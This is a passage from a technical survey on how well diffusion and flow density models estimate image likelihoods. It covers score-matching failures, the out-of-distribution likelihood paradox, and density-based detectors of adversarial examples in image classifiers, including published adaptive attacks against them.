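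### Accurate slopes with wrong values

The opposite failure requires two peaks far apart. Suppose the data come equally from two bell curves of variance 1, centered at $-10$ and 10, and the model has the right curves but gives them weights of 1% and 99%. Near each peak, the score depends only on that peak's shape, not its weight. The model's score therefore differs noticeably from the data's only in the middle, more than nine standard deviations from either peak, where there are almost no data.

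| Error in the model | Largest error in log density near the data | Average likelihood loss | Average squared score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple of height 0.01 | 0.01 nats | 0.000025 nats | 2 |
| Weights of 1% and 99% instead of 50% each | 3.9 nats | 1.6 nats | about $10^{-20}$ |

*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes this limitation for two completely separate components, where the score matching loss is the same however the components are weighted. If some density connects the components, score matching finds the right weights in theory, but in practice few or no samples between them provide too little evidence. Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, connect the problem to the isoperimetric constant, which is large when a region of low probability nearly cuts the distribution in two. Score matching then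 needs much more data than likelihood training to reach the same accuracy.

Adding noise can partly fix this. If you add noise of variance 100 to the example, the two peaks merge into one broad hump whose shape depends on the weights, so you can infer the weights from the score at that noise level. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* that for mixtures of Gaussians, under mild conditions, a small training loss over all noise levels guarantees a small error in the weights. The size of that error depends on how much of the training falls on informative noise levels, and they found that some noise schedules lead models to exaggerate a peak.

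Training at a single low noise level is not enough to learn the weights of a mixture's peaks, even for a network that also learns how the density changes with the noise. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) compared mixtures whose left peak had weights from 0.2 to 0.8. At low noise, the ordinary scores and the derivatives with respect to the noise level were nearly identical across the mixtures. The paper proposes training the energies to classify samples by noise level, a task whose correct answers depend on the weights.

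### The 1,000-dimensional experiment

Two peaks can share a center and still be far apart, as in the test that dual score matching passed and ordinary score matching failed. Guth and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centered at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. These Gaussians would overlap heavily in one dimension, but in 1,000 dimensions nearly all samples from the narrow one lie about 31.6 from the center and nearly all samples from the wide one about 126.5, with practically none in between.

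The true log density is about 1,386 nats higher on the inner shell than on the outer one. A network trained on slopes can get this difference only by adding up the slopes along a path between the shells. With increasing radius $r$, the log density falls at a rate of $r$ until a radius of about 54, more than 30 standard deviations outside the inner shell, and then at a rate of $r/16$. If a network put this change at 60 instead, its slopes on both shells would still be right, but it would overstate the difference by about 300 nats.

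Something like this happened in the experiment. Ordinary score matching failed because it learned accurate slopes only where there were data. Guth and colleagues add that the difference between the shells depended on the network's random starting values, so a second run would produce a different result.

The test favored both methods, because the network's formula was already a mixture of two round Gaussian-like terms and training only had to find their parameters. The failure of ordinary score matching is therefore more striking, but the success of the dual method is weaker evidence that it would work on photographs, for which nobody knows the right formula.

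Inspecting samples would not have exposed the failure. In *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) study data that lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface. They prove that the most common sampler, run in continuous time, still generates points on the surface when the error in the score is up to half the true score's length at every point and noise level. However, the points may be distributed over the surface in the wrong proportions. For images, this would mean that every sample looks realistic while the model's density is far off.

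### The curse of dimensionality

More data reduce all these errors, but in high dimensions the general theory is discouraging. Statisticians measure the difficulty of a problem by its minimax rate, which is how fast the error of the best possible method shrinks on the hardest density in some class. For a density in $d$ dimensions with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation*, give the classical rate, which they credit to Stone:

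$$\text{error} \sim n^{-\beta/(2\beta + d)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples. With $\beta = 2$ and one dimension, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many samples. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it takes $2^{1538}$ times as many, or about $10^{463}$.

Learning slopes instead of values doesn't help. Wibisono and colleagues prove that the squared error of the best score estimate shrinks as $n^{-2/(d+4)}$ when the true score changes at a limited rate, so halving the error requires increasing $n$ by the same factor of $10^{463}$. A better architecture can't beat a minimax rate, because the rate applies to every method. *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* (2023) shows that diffusion models attain the best rate, whose exponent still depends on $d$. According to *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017), the dimension must grow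 at least slightly more slowly than the logarithm of $n$ for the error to vanish. For the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet64, that logarithm is about 14.

These rates are for average errors. The minimax rate for the largest error at any point is only slightly slower, with $\log n / n$ in place of $1/n$, but the usual training methods are not guaranteed to achieve it. In *A model-based approach to density estimation in sup-norm*, Maillard (2025) points out that maximum likelihood can be arbitrarily far from the best choice under a different measure of error, and constructs an estimator designed for the largest error instead.

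Even that guarantee would be the wrong one for a detector, because it limits the error in $p$ and not in $\log p$. Suppose the true density at some input is a billionth of its peak value. An error of a thousandth of the peak would count as small, yet it could make the input look a million times more probable than it is. A bound on absolute error is therefore least informative in low-density regions, where adversarial examples are supposed to lie.

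### Structure in real images

The minimax rate covers every smooth density, including ones that no camera would produce, so photographs need not be the hardest case. Networks evidently learn something from far fewer than $10^{463}$ images. For example, Guth and colleagues' two networks nearly agreed after training on 100,000 images each.

There are several theories of what makes image densities easier to estimate. If the data lie on a flat subspace of lower dimension, *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators* shows that the smaller dimension can replace $d$ in the rate. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) extends this kind of result to curved surfaces, where the curvature also matters. *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) instead assumes that the density is a product of factors that each involve only a few variables, and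 proves that diffusion models can exploit this structure without knowing the factors in advance.

Vandermeulen and colleagues use the fact that pixels depend mostly on their neighbors. In CIFAR-10, a pixel is correlated with much of the image, but once the values in a surrounding ring of pixels are known, it is hardly correlated with anything beyond the ring. They represent such dependencies as a graph and define its resilience as the smallest number of rounds needed to remove every pixel, when each round removes one pixel from every connected piece. Resilience replaces the dimension in the sample requirement, and for a square grid it grows only in proportion to the side length, not the number of pixels. This greatly reduces the number of images needed, but not enough by itself. With a resilience of 32, halving the error would still take about 17 billion times as many images.

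The low-dimensional theories have a similar problem. Guth and colleagues measured the effective dimension around photographs and found that it was nearly as high as the number of pixels for densely textured images, even over fairly large neighborhoods. They conclude that these dimensions are too high to explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality, and suspect that some further regularity, not yet described, is involved.

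For a defense, the more important limit of these results is the kind of accuracy they guarantee. The results from Vandermeulen and colleagues and those on factorizable densities both bound the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of images. The mixture with 1% junk is within 0.01 of the true distribution in total variation distance. So a model could satisfy a very strong guarantee of this type and still overrate all $10^{2310}$ of the overrated images in that mixture.

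The evidence close to real images is mixed. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, trained two denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 face photographs and compared the directions in which they moved noisy images. The directions were very similar when there was a lot of noise, but at $\sigma = 0.001$ their cosine similarity was only 0.55, where 1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. That noise is about a quarter of the smallest step between pixel values, so the disagreement may partly concern detail finer than the stored images contain. It is harder to dismiss their finding that at $\sigma = 0.05$, which they note is larger than a typical attack, denoising brought images hardly any closer to the clean originals, and with less noise it moved them further away.

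This doesn't seem to be true of all denoisers. Guth and colleagues' network removed almost three quarters of the squared error at $\sigma \approx 0.03$ and about a tenth at $\sigma = 0.001$, in a single step. Pavlova and Wei used many steps and a different dataset, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Both experiments used random noise, so they measure typical performance over random directions rather than performance in directions chosen by an attacker.

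Further from the data, there is no theory to rely on. Guth and colleagues say that their training does not control the energy outside the support of the data, so the model may not reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs. They say that all current score-based and unnormalized energy-based methods share this limitation. They conjecture that a low training loss at least keeps the variance of the energy error small, but that variance is an average over noisy versions of real images.

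## Images that receive the wrong likelihood

Out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, were causing trouble for density models well before dual score matching. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and then computed its likelihoods for SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. They did the same with gray pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and handwritten digits (MNIST). The results are in bits per dimension, where lower means more probable:

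| Glow's training data | Test images from the same source | Images from the other source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the wrong dataset. The gap for CIFAR-10 is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, so a house-number image with average log-likelihood for its dataset has about $10^{994}$ times the density of a CIFAR-10 test image with average log-likelihood. Histograms showed that the whole set of house numbers had shifted toward higher likelihood, so the gap was not due to a few outliers.

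The same thing happened with PixelCNN and with variational autoencoders, which generate images from a compressed code. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. An image of a single color received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

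### Variance, complexity and neighboring pixels

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for the cause in the two terms of the flow's formula. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount, which reversed the order. They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and house numbers still received higher likelihoods.

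For this constant-volume model they approximated the log density by a quadratic around a mean $x_0$ that both datasets roughly share. If $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_p$ are the covariances of the new data and the training data, the difference in average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p_\theta(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p_\theta(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_p)\right\}$$

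The log density curves downward around $x_0$, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. The variances, summed over the pixels of each color channel, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The approximation therefore predicts the reversal for any model parameters. It also predicts that moving all pixel values toward middle gray raises the likelihood, which it did for both datasets.

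In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) proposed that the likelihood an image receives depends mainly on its complexity, which they measured by its size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across a dozen datasets was stronger than −0.9. A detector could use PNG file size instead of likelihood and perform about the same.

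In a controlled test, Serrà and colleagues averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose at every step. Averaging makes the noise simpler but also shrinks its variance, so this test can't show whether complexity or variance explains the rise. The digits are more informative because their black backgrounds lie far from middle gray. The variance argument would suggest a low likelihood for them under a CIFAR-10 model, but they were among the most probable images tested, so complexity seems the better explanation.

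A network trained on clothing can assign a high likelihood to digits. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines how this happens in RealNVP, a flow that, like Glow, uses one part of the image to shift and scale the rest. The likelihood is high when the network can predict the rest accurately, because it can then subtract the prediction and stretch what remains. In the standard design, the pixels of the two parts alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so the network can predict a pixel from its neighbors. A pixel surrounded by black is probably black in both a shoe and a digit, so a network that learned to predict pixels in clothing can also predict them in digits.

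Hiding half of the image at a time does not prevent this. The first layer predicts the hidden half poorly, but it stores information about the visible half there, and the next layer uses that information to predict the visible half. In this way, a network trained only on clothing could reconstruct half of a digit almost perfectly. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a narrow bottleneck to the prediction network, clothing kept its likelihood and the likelihood of digits fell below that of clothing. The same change helped less with a model trained on celebrity faces (CelebA), which still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

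They also trained flows on the features that an image classifier extracts, instead of on raw pixels. The flows trained on faces and on house numbers then detected images from the other datasets almost perfectly. The CIFAR-10 flow improved too, but its AUROC against house numbers was only 73%. The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random outside image a higher anomaly score than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%.

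Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, suspected that out-of-distribution images receive high likelihoods because most flows start from a single Gaussian. A smooth invertible function cannot split one cluster into several, so it leaves regions of high density connecting them. Starting from a mixture with two peaks lowered the likelihood of digits under a model trained on trousers and sneakers. However, digits also had a high likelihood under a single-Gaussian model trained on trousers alone, which had no separate classes to connect, so these connecting regions can't be the only cause.

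### Typical sets

A more radical explanation is that high density is the wrong thing to look for. A Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in 3,072 dimensions, centered on a plain gray image, shows why. Its log density at a distance $r$ from the center is $-r^2/2$ plus a constant. As in the 1,000-dimensional experiment, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, this time about $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or 55, from the center. The log density at the center is therefore about 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample, which makes the density about $10^{667}$ times higher. Yet no sample looks like the gray image, because there is almost no volume near the center.

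Information theorists call this shell the typical set: the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea into a test that rejects inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, it computes

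$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, the defender draws many random batches of the same size from held-out images, computes $\hat\epsilon$ for each, and takes the value that 99% of them stay below. A batch with a larger $\hat\epsilon$ counts as out-of-distribution.

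With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images and about 1% of ordinary batches. When the batches held two images, it flagged only 42% of the house-number batches. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are all ordinary or all foreign, and an attacker may need only one image.

Larger batches don't help when the two sources have similar likelihoods. PixelCNN trained on clothing gave letters in various fonts (NotMNIST) nearly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test detected about 1% of them even in batches of 25. For Glow trained on faces, the average for CIFAR-10 was closer to $\hat H$ than the average for new faces, so no threshold could reject CIFAR-10 and accept new faces.

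The idea is also less clear-cut for photographs than the Gaussian example suggests. The log densities of the Gaussian's samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so a peak 1,536 nats higher stands out. Guth and colleagues computed the log densities of 50,000 gray ImageNet test images of 64 by 64 pixels and found a range of 34.4 decibels per dimension. Ten decibels per dimension correspond to a factor of 10 for each of the 4,096 pixels, so the most probable image had about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the density of the least probable one.

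A dataset of 50,000 images can include some with low probability density because the chance of seeing a kind of image is its density times the volume it occupies. The low-density kinds must occupy a volume large enough to nearly offset their enormously lower density. The photographs with the highest density show small objects on blank backgrounds, and there are relatively few ways to make such a picture. Those with the lowest density are full of texture. The distribution also has a long tail toward high density, so a typicality test that rejects images with unusually high density will reject some good photographs of a bird against the sky.

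### Blurs and cartoons in diffusion models

Diffusion models learn slopes instead of maximizing an exact likelihood, but they also assign higher likelihood to simple images. Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images that a diffusion model makes most probable. They started from a partly noisy image and followed the learned score back to a clean one without adding noise. In the notation used earlier, the equation is $dy_t/dt = -s_\theta(y_t, t)$, and its pull toward higher density is twice as strong as that of the probability-flow equation. It finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, but on CIFAR-10 it produced images that were more probable than all 512 ordinary samples at each noise level they compared.

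These images do not look like good photographs. Starting from a lot of noise gives blank images, a moderate amount gives flat, cartoon-like drawings even though the training data contained no cartoons, and a little gives blurry pictures. An ordinary sampler practically never produces such images, for the same reason that samples from a Gaussian never equal its mean.

Blurring real photographs had a similar effect. On face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels (FFHQ-256), more blur always meant a higher likelihood. The model's log-likelihood also had a 97% correlation with the size of the image's PNG file, a measure of how much information the image contains. That figure comes from 1,344 images, in seven sets of 192 with a different strength of blur for each set, including none. Blur changes both quantities, so the correlation could be weaker among unblurred photographs.

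### Estimation error or true property

It is tempting to call all of this a failure of the models. But a perfect model could rank the datasets in the same order. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity that they credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For training data $P$ and other data $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \text{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

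With a perfect model, $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$ is zero. The left side is still negative if the entropy of $P$ exceeds that of $Q$ by more than $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, which measures how poorly the model fits $Q$.

In experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues, Glow trained on house numbers reaches 2.057 bits per dimension on them, so their entropy is at most that. The CIFAR-10 model needs 2.389 bits per dimension for the same images. It therefore penalizes house numbers for differing from its training data by at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. They still receive higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images because they are so much simpler.

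The models may even assign too little probability to the plainest images. At 0.589 bits per dimension, Glow assigns a single-color image a probability of about $10^{-545}$. If one photograph in a trillion were a single color, because of a lens cap or a failed sensor, and all 16.8 million colors were equally likely, each such image would have a true probability of about $10^{-20}$.

There is little sign that better models are better detectors, as they should be if estimation error were the main problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds no strong link between a generative model's quality and its ability to detect images from outside CIFAR-10, and reports that a diffusion transformer can fail catastrophically. In its one-dimensional example, the ordinary data follow a bell curve centered at 0 and the foreign data one centered at 2, both with variance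 1. The exact density of the ordinary data ranks a random pair correctly 86% of the time. A wrong model centered far to the left would do so 92% of the time, because it assigns lower density to larger values. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows mostly outperform fully trained ones, though Nalisnick and colleagues found no point in training at which their CIFAR-10 model ranked the images correctly.

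There is also good evidence that some likelihoods are wrong. In the bottleneck experiment, two models gave clothing the same likelihood but ranked digits in opposite ways, so at least one must be badly wrong about digits. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that for any density and any finite set of foreign images, another density exists that matches the first on every training image and is as high as you like on the foreign ones. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the architecture determines which one a model learns.

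Some of the spread that Guth and colleagues measured among photographs may also be an artifact of scale. The spread is 11.4 bits per pixel, more than the 8 bits that a gray pixel holds, which suggests that the model concentrates density in regions smaller than one pixel step.

The tendency of models to assign higher likelihoods to simple images is probably mostly real, but the exact likelihood for any particular kind of foreign image depends heavily on the network. A perfect model would remove this dependence but still assign higher likelihoods to simple images.

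### What a perturbation does to the likelihood

Random noise makes an image more complex, which lowers its likelihood under any density model. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers before passing them to a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from close to 0 to nearly 1 once the standard deviation passed about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 pixel steps.

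A bound in their paper explains why it happens there. The entropy of a noisy image is at least the entropy of the noise, which is 3.40 bits per dimension at that strength, and no model can describe data in fewer bits on average than their entropy. Any model therefore needs at least 3.40 bits per dimension for the noisy house numbers, close to the 3.46 that Nalisnick and colleagues' model needs for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Once the noise strength is slightly above 0.0104, the bound guarantees that the noisy house numbers take more bits than the CIFAR-10 images.

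This looks promising for a detector, since many adversarial perturbations resemble fine-grained noise. But the guarantee is an average over random noise, and the perturbation an attacker picks need not lower the likelihood much.

Smooth changes can leave an image's likelihood unchanged or even raise it. Guth and colleagues found that brightness hardly affects the probability of an image and that lower contrast increases it. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can brighten a whole image by 8 steps, or shrink its contrast toward middle gray by about 6%. Neither change alone is likely to fool a good classifier, but an attacker could use the likelihood gained by removing contrast or fine detail to offset the likelihood lost by adding a harmful pattern elsewhere in the image.

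An attacker can add even more noise to a simple image without making its likelihood unusually low. The log-likelihood of a house-number image is about 3,300 bits above the CIFAR-10 average, and by the same calculation, it takes noise of up to about 2.6 steps per pixel value to bring it down to that average. A one-sided threshold strict enough to catch the altered image would also reject many textured photographs.

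### Detectors that use other statistics

One response is to correct the likelihood for complexity. Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per dimension, from the model's value:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x)$$

A high score means that a general-purpose compressor describes the image well compared with the model. The score is a likelihood ratio in which the compressor serves as a model for all images. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using this score raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950.

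It helped much less with images of similar complexity. Against CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in other classes, the AUROC for an improved PixelCNN rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. Glow did better, at 0.736. But its score also separated CIFAR-10's test images from the training images with an AUROC of 0.618, so some of that success may only reflect which images the model was trained on.

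Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, adds noise to every input before computing the likelihood, and adds more if the input looks unlike the training images to a separate, pretrained classifier. They compared it with other corrections on single images, using one flow for all of them. Some of their AUROC values are:

| Ordinary / foreign data | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | SPEM | Similarity alone |
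|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Faces / CIFAR-10 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Digits / clothing | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The complexity correction makes the likelihood work on the first pair but fail on the last, where the raw likelihood already worked. SPEM does well on every pair, but so does the classifier's similarity measure without a density model. SPEM also works about as well when the flow receives only the noise, not the image. From this, Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy dominates a flow's likelihood. The good results in this table are therefore weak evidence that the density model helps, although SPEM did beat similarity alone in a test with an artificially weakened similarity measure.

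Diffusion models offer statistics that depend on the shape of the density near the input. Barkley (2025), in *SCOPED*, combines the squared length of the score with the sum of the score's derivatives, the divergence that also appears in the probability-flow formula. For any smooth density that vanishes far away, the average squared length equals minus the average divergence. For a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in $D$ dimensions, the ratio of the two at a single point is

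$$\frac{\|s(x)\|^2}{-\operatorname{div} s(x)} = \frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{D\sigma^2}$$

The ratio is 1 on the shell where the samples lie and 0 at the peak, so it can detect an input that is too probable. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the ratio need not be 1 for other data, but finds that it stays consistent for ordinary inputs and shifts for out-of-distribution ones. Barkley therefore learns which values are normal from ordinary data instead of using a fixed threshold. In the simplest case, the method needs one pass through the network and one derivative, about a tenth of the passes that earlier diffusion detectors needed, and is nearly as accurate as the best of them.

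Other detectors examine the input at several noise levels. Abdi (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, measures how quickly the score changes over five steps of added noise. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares noisy versions of the input with the model's reconstructions at each level, using several similarity measures. It keeps all the results instead of reducing them to a single number, which makes it possible to distinguish different kinds of shift, such as a loss of fine detail and a change in overall structure.

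These statistics avoid the worst confusion between simple and familiar images, because they don't rank inputs by density alone. But they are computed from the same learned scores, and an adaptive attacker can search for images with normal values of them, just as for images with a high likelihood.

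## Rejecting inputs whose estimated density is low

The simplest density-based defense rejects any input whose estimated density falls below a threshold. *FlowGuard* (2026) applies this rule to an intrusion detector for energy systems, to catch attackers who try to copy the detector by sending it synthetic queries. It flags queries whose likelihood is below the range of legitimate ones. It also warns that defenders must check which end of the likelihood range is suspicious for their data, since models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs, as those trained on CIFAR-10 can do with images of house numbers.

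### PixelDefend's rank test

A log-likelihood doesn't say by itself whether an image is unusual. Song and colleagues therefore compared each new image with the training images. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and computed the probability of all $N = 50{,}000$ images in the training set. For a new image, they counted the training images that were no more probable than it. If that count is $T$, the p-value is

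$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}$$

An image that outranks only 499 training images has a p-value of about 0.01. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the training images, every rank is equally likely, so a defender who rejects p-values up to 0.01 will reject about 1% of ordinary images. This works only if the model assigns similar densities to new photographs and training images. A PixelCNN that had memorized its training images would rank new photographs too low and cause many false alarms. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so this was not a serious problem.

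They then used five methods to change each pixel value in the test images by up to 8 levels. The test best detected random noise and two attacks that make large changes, the fast gradient sign method, which takes one full-sized step in the direction that raises the classifier's error, and an iterative version of it. It was less effective at detecting DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for the smallest change that alters the label, though their p-values still differed clearly from those of clean images. The Carlini-Wagner attack and the iterative attack both reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, so the test responds more to how much an image has changed than to how much the change lowers accuracy.

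Random noise is the clearest example. At a threshold of 4.5 bits per dimension, the detector would reject 9,874 of 10,000 noisy test images and only 175 of 10,000 clean ones. But the classifier still labels most of the noisy images correctly, so at least 8,600 of those rejections would be unnecessary.

Song and colleagues reply that the data don't guarantee this robustness to noise. They describe a second classifier that agrees with the first below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random above it. It would get about 90.6% of clean images right but only 11.0% of noisy ones, so good accuracy on clean images doesn't show that a classifier can handle noise. This is a fair reason to be cautious with an untested classifier, but a defender who has already checked that the classifier handles noise well gives up correct answers by rejecting noisy images.

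The entropy bound from the previous section explains why noise is easy to detect. The noise added to each pixel value is one of 17 equally likely values, so its entropy is $\log_2 17$, or 4.09 bits. Apart from small effects at black and white, the noisy images must average at least that many bits per dimension, while clean test images average about 3.0. The bound does not help a defender detect an attack in this way. An attack without random steps turns each photograph into a single altered image, so the altered images have no more entropy than the originals.

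The test is also one-tailed, so an image that is more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1 and passes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower an image's probability but not those that raise it.

### Attacking the classifier and detector together

All five alterations ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker would include its score in the search. If the detector rejects inputs with a density below $\tau$, the attacker can look within the perturbation budget for an image $x'$ that minimizes

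$$\ell(x') + \lambda \max\big(\log \tau - \log p_\theta(x'),\, 0\big)$$

The first term, $\ell$, falls as the classifier's output moves toward the wrong label. The second term penalizes detection and is zero once the image passes the threshold, so the attacker can then concentrate on the classifier. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors can look effective against attacks on the classifier but fail when the attacker also optimizes against the detector's score. It adds that detection can remain as difficult as robust classification when the attacker is fully informed.

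In defense of their purification method, Song and colleagues argued that such attacks should be hard because the classifier and the density model are trained separately, so the direction that fools the classifier has little to do with the direction that raises the density. But this may help the attacker. In 3,072 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so a small step along one hardly affects progress along the other. The attack would be harder if the two directions were opposed, so that every change that fooled the classifier also lowered the density.

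### Ten detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered attackers who don't know about the detector, attackers who know the method but not the trained detector, and attackers who know everything about it. Six detectors were much weaker than their developers had believed, even against attackers who didn't know about them. Against fully informed attackers, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

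One of the ten was a density threshold, though on a classifier's internal features instead of pixels. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) had introduced it and reported AUROC values of 90% or more in some cases, when combined with a measure of the classifier's uncertainty. If $h(x)$ is the output of the classifier's last hidden layer and $X_t$ is the set of training images in the class $t$ that the classifier assigns, the kernel density estimate is

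$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The estimated density is high when the input's features lie close to those of many training images in the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, a detector that rejects low-density inputs failed even against attacks that made no attempt to evade it. Carlini and Wagner found that the adversarial image had a higher estimated density than the original 80% of the time, so a low-density threshold would tend to reject the original instead of the adversarial image.

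The detector did better on the MNIST digits, where it detected attacks by people who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then added a penalty to the attack that fell to zero once an image had a higher density than half of the training images. The attack succeeded, but the average ℓ2 size of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. The attacker needed little information about the detector, since the attack worked equally well when the attacker built a substitute from only 5% of the training data and the defender used the other 95%.

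Another of the ten detectors shows how easily an evaluation can mislead. It runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flags inputs whose predictions vary. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They then changed the attack's objective so that an image had to fool many versions of the network at once, each with a fixed set of parts switched off, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, this attack required changes about five times as large as usual, though still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

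They also recommend reporting how many adversarial examples a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs. Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high in practice, since a service that receives a million ordinary images a day would reject 10,000 of them.

None of the ten detectors used a neural density model of the pixels, so the study doesn't directly show that PixelDefend's detector fails. Song and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on their purification method but don't report trying one on the rank test.

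### Averaging the score over noise levels

Diffusion models offer another statistic, the score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that adversarial images tend to have longer scores than ordinary ones. However, the two groups overlap a lot, and the result depends heavily on the noise level. They therefore add increasing amounts of noise to the input and average the scores:

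$$S(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_\theta(x_t, t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ of the diffusion process. The method uses only the first 20 of 1,000 steps for CIFAR-10 and the first 50 for ImageNet. The result, called the expected perturbation score, is a vector with as many entries as the image. The detector uses a small trained network to help compare this vector with those of ordinary images, and flags inputs that differ too much.

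Zhang and colleagues tested the detector with twelve attacks on the classifier. The table gives the lowest AUROC for any of the twelve:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, budget 4/255 | ImageNet, budget 4/255 | ImageNet, budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Length of the score at one noise level | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Length of the averaged score | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
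| Averaged score with the trained comparison | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

These results are excellent, but on ImageNet they depend on the trained comparison. At the smallest budget, the length of the averaged score detects some attacks hardly better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues trained the comparison on 20,000 adversarial images from two versions of the fast gradient sign method. The detector has therefore learned what both photographs and adversarial perturbations look like, though it did generalize to the other attacks.

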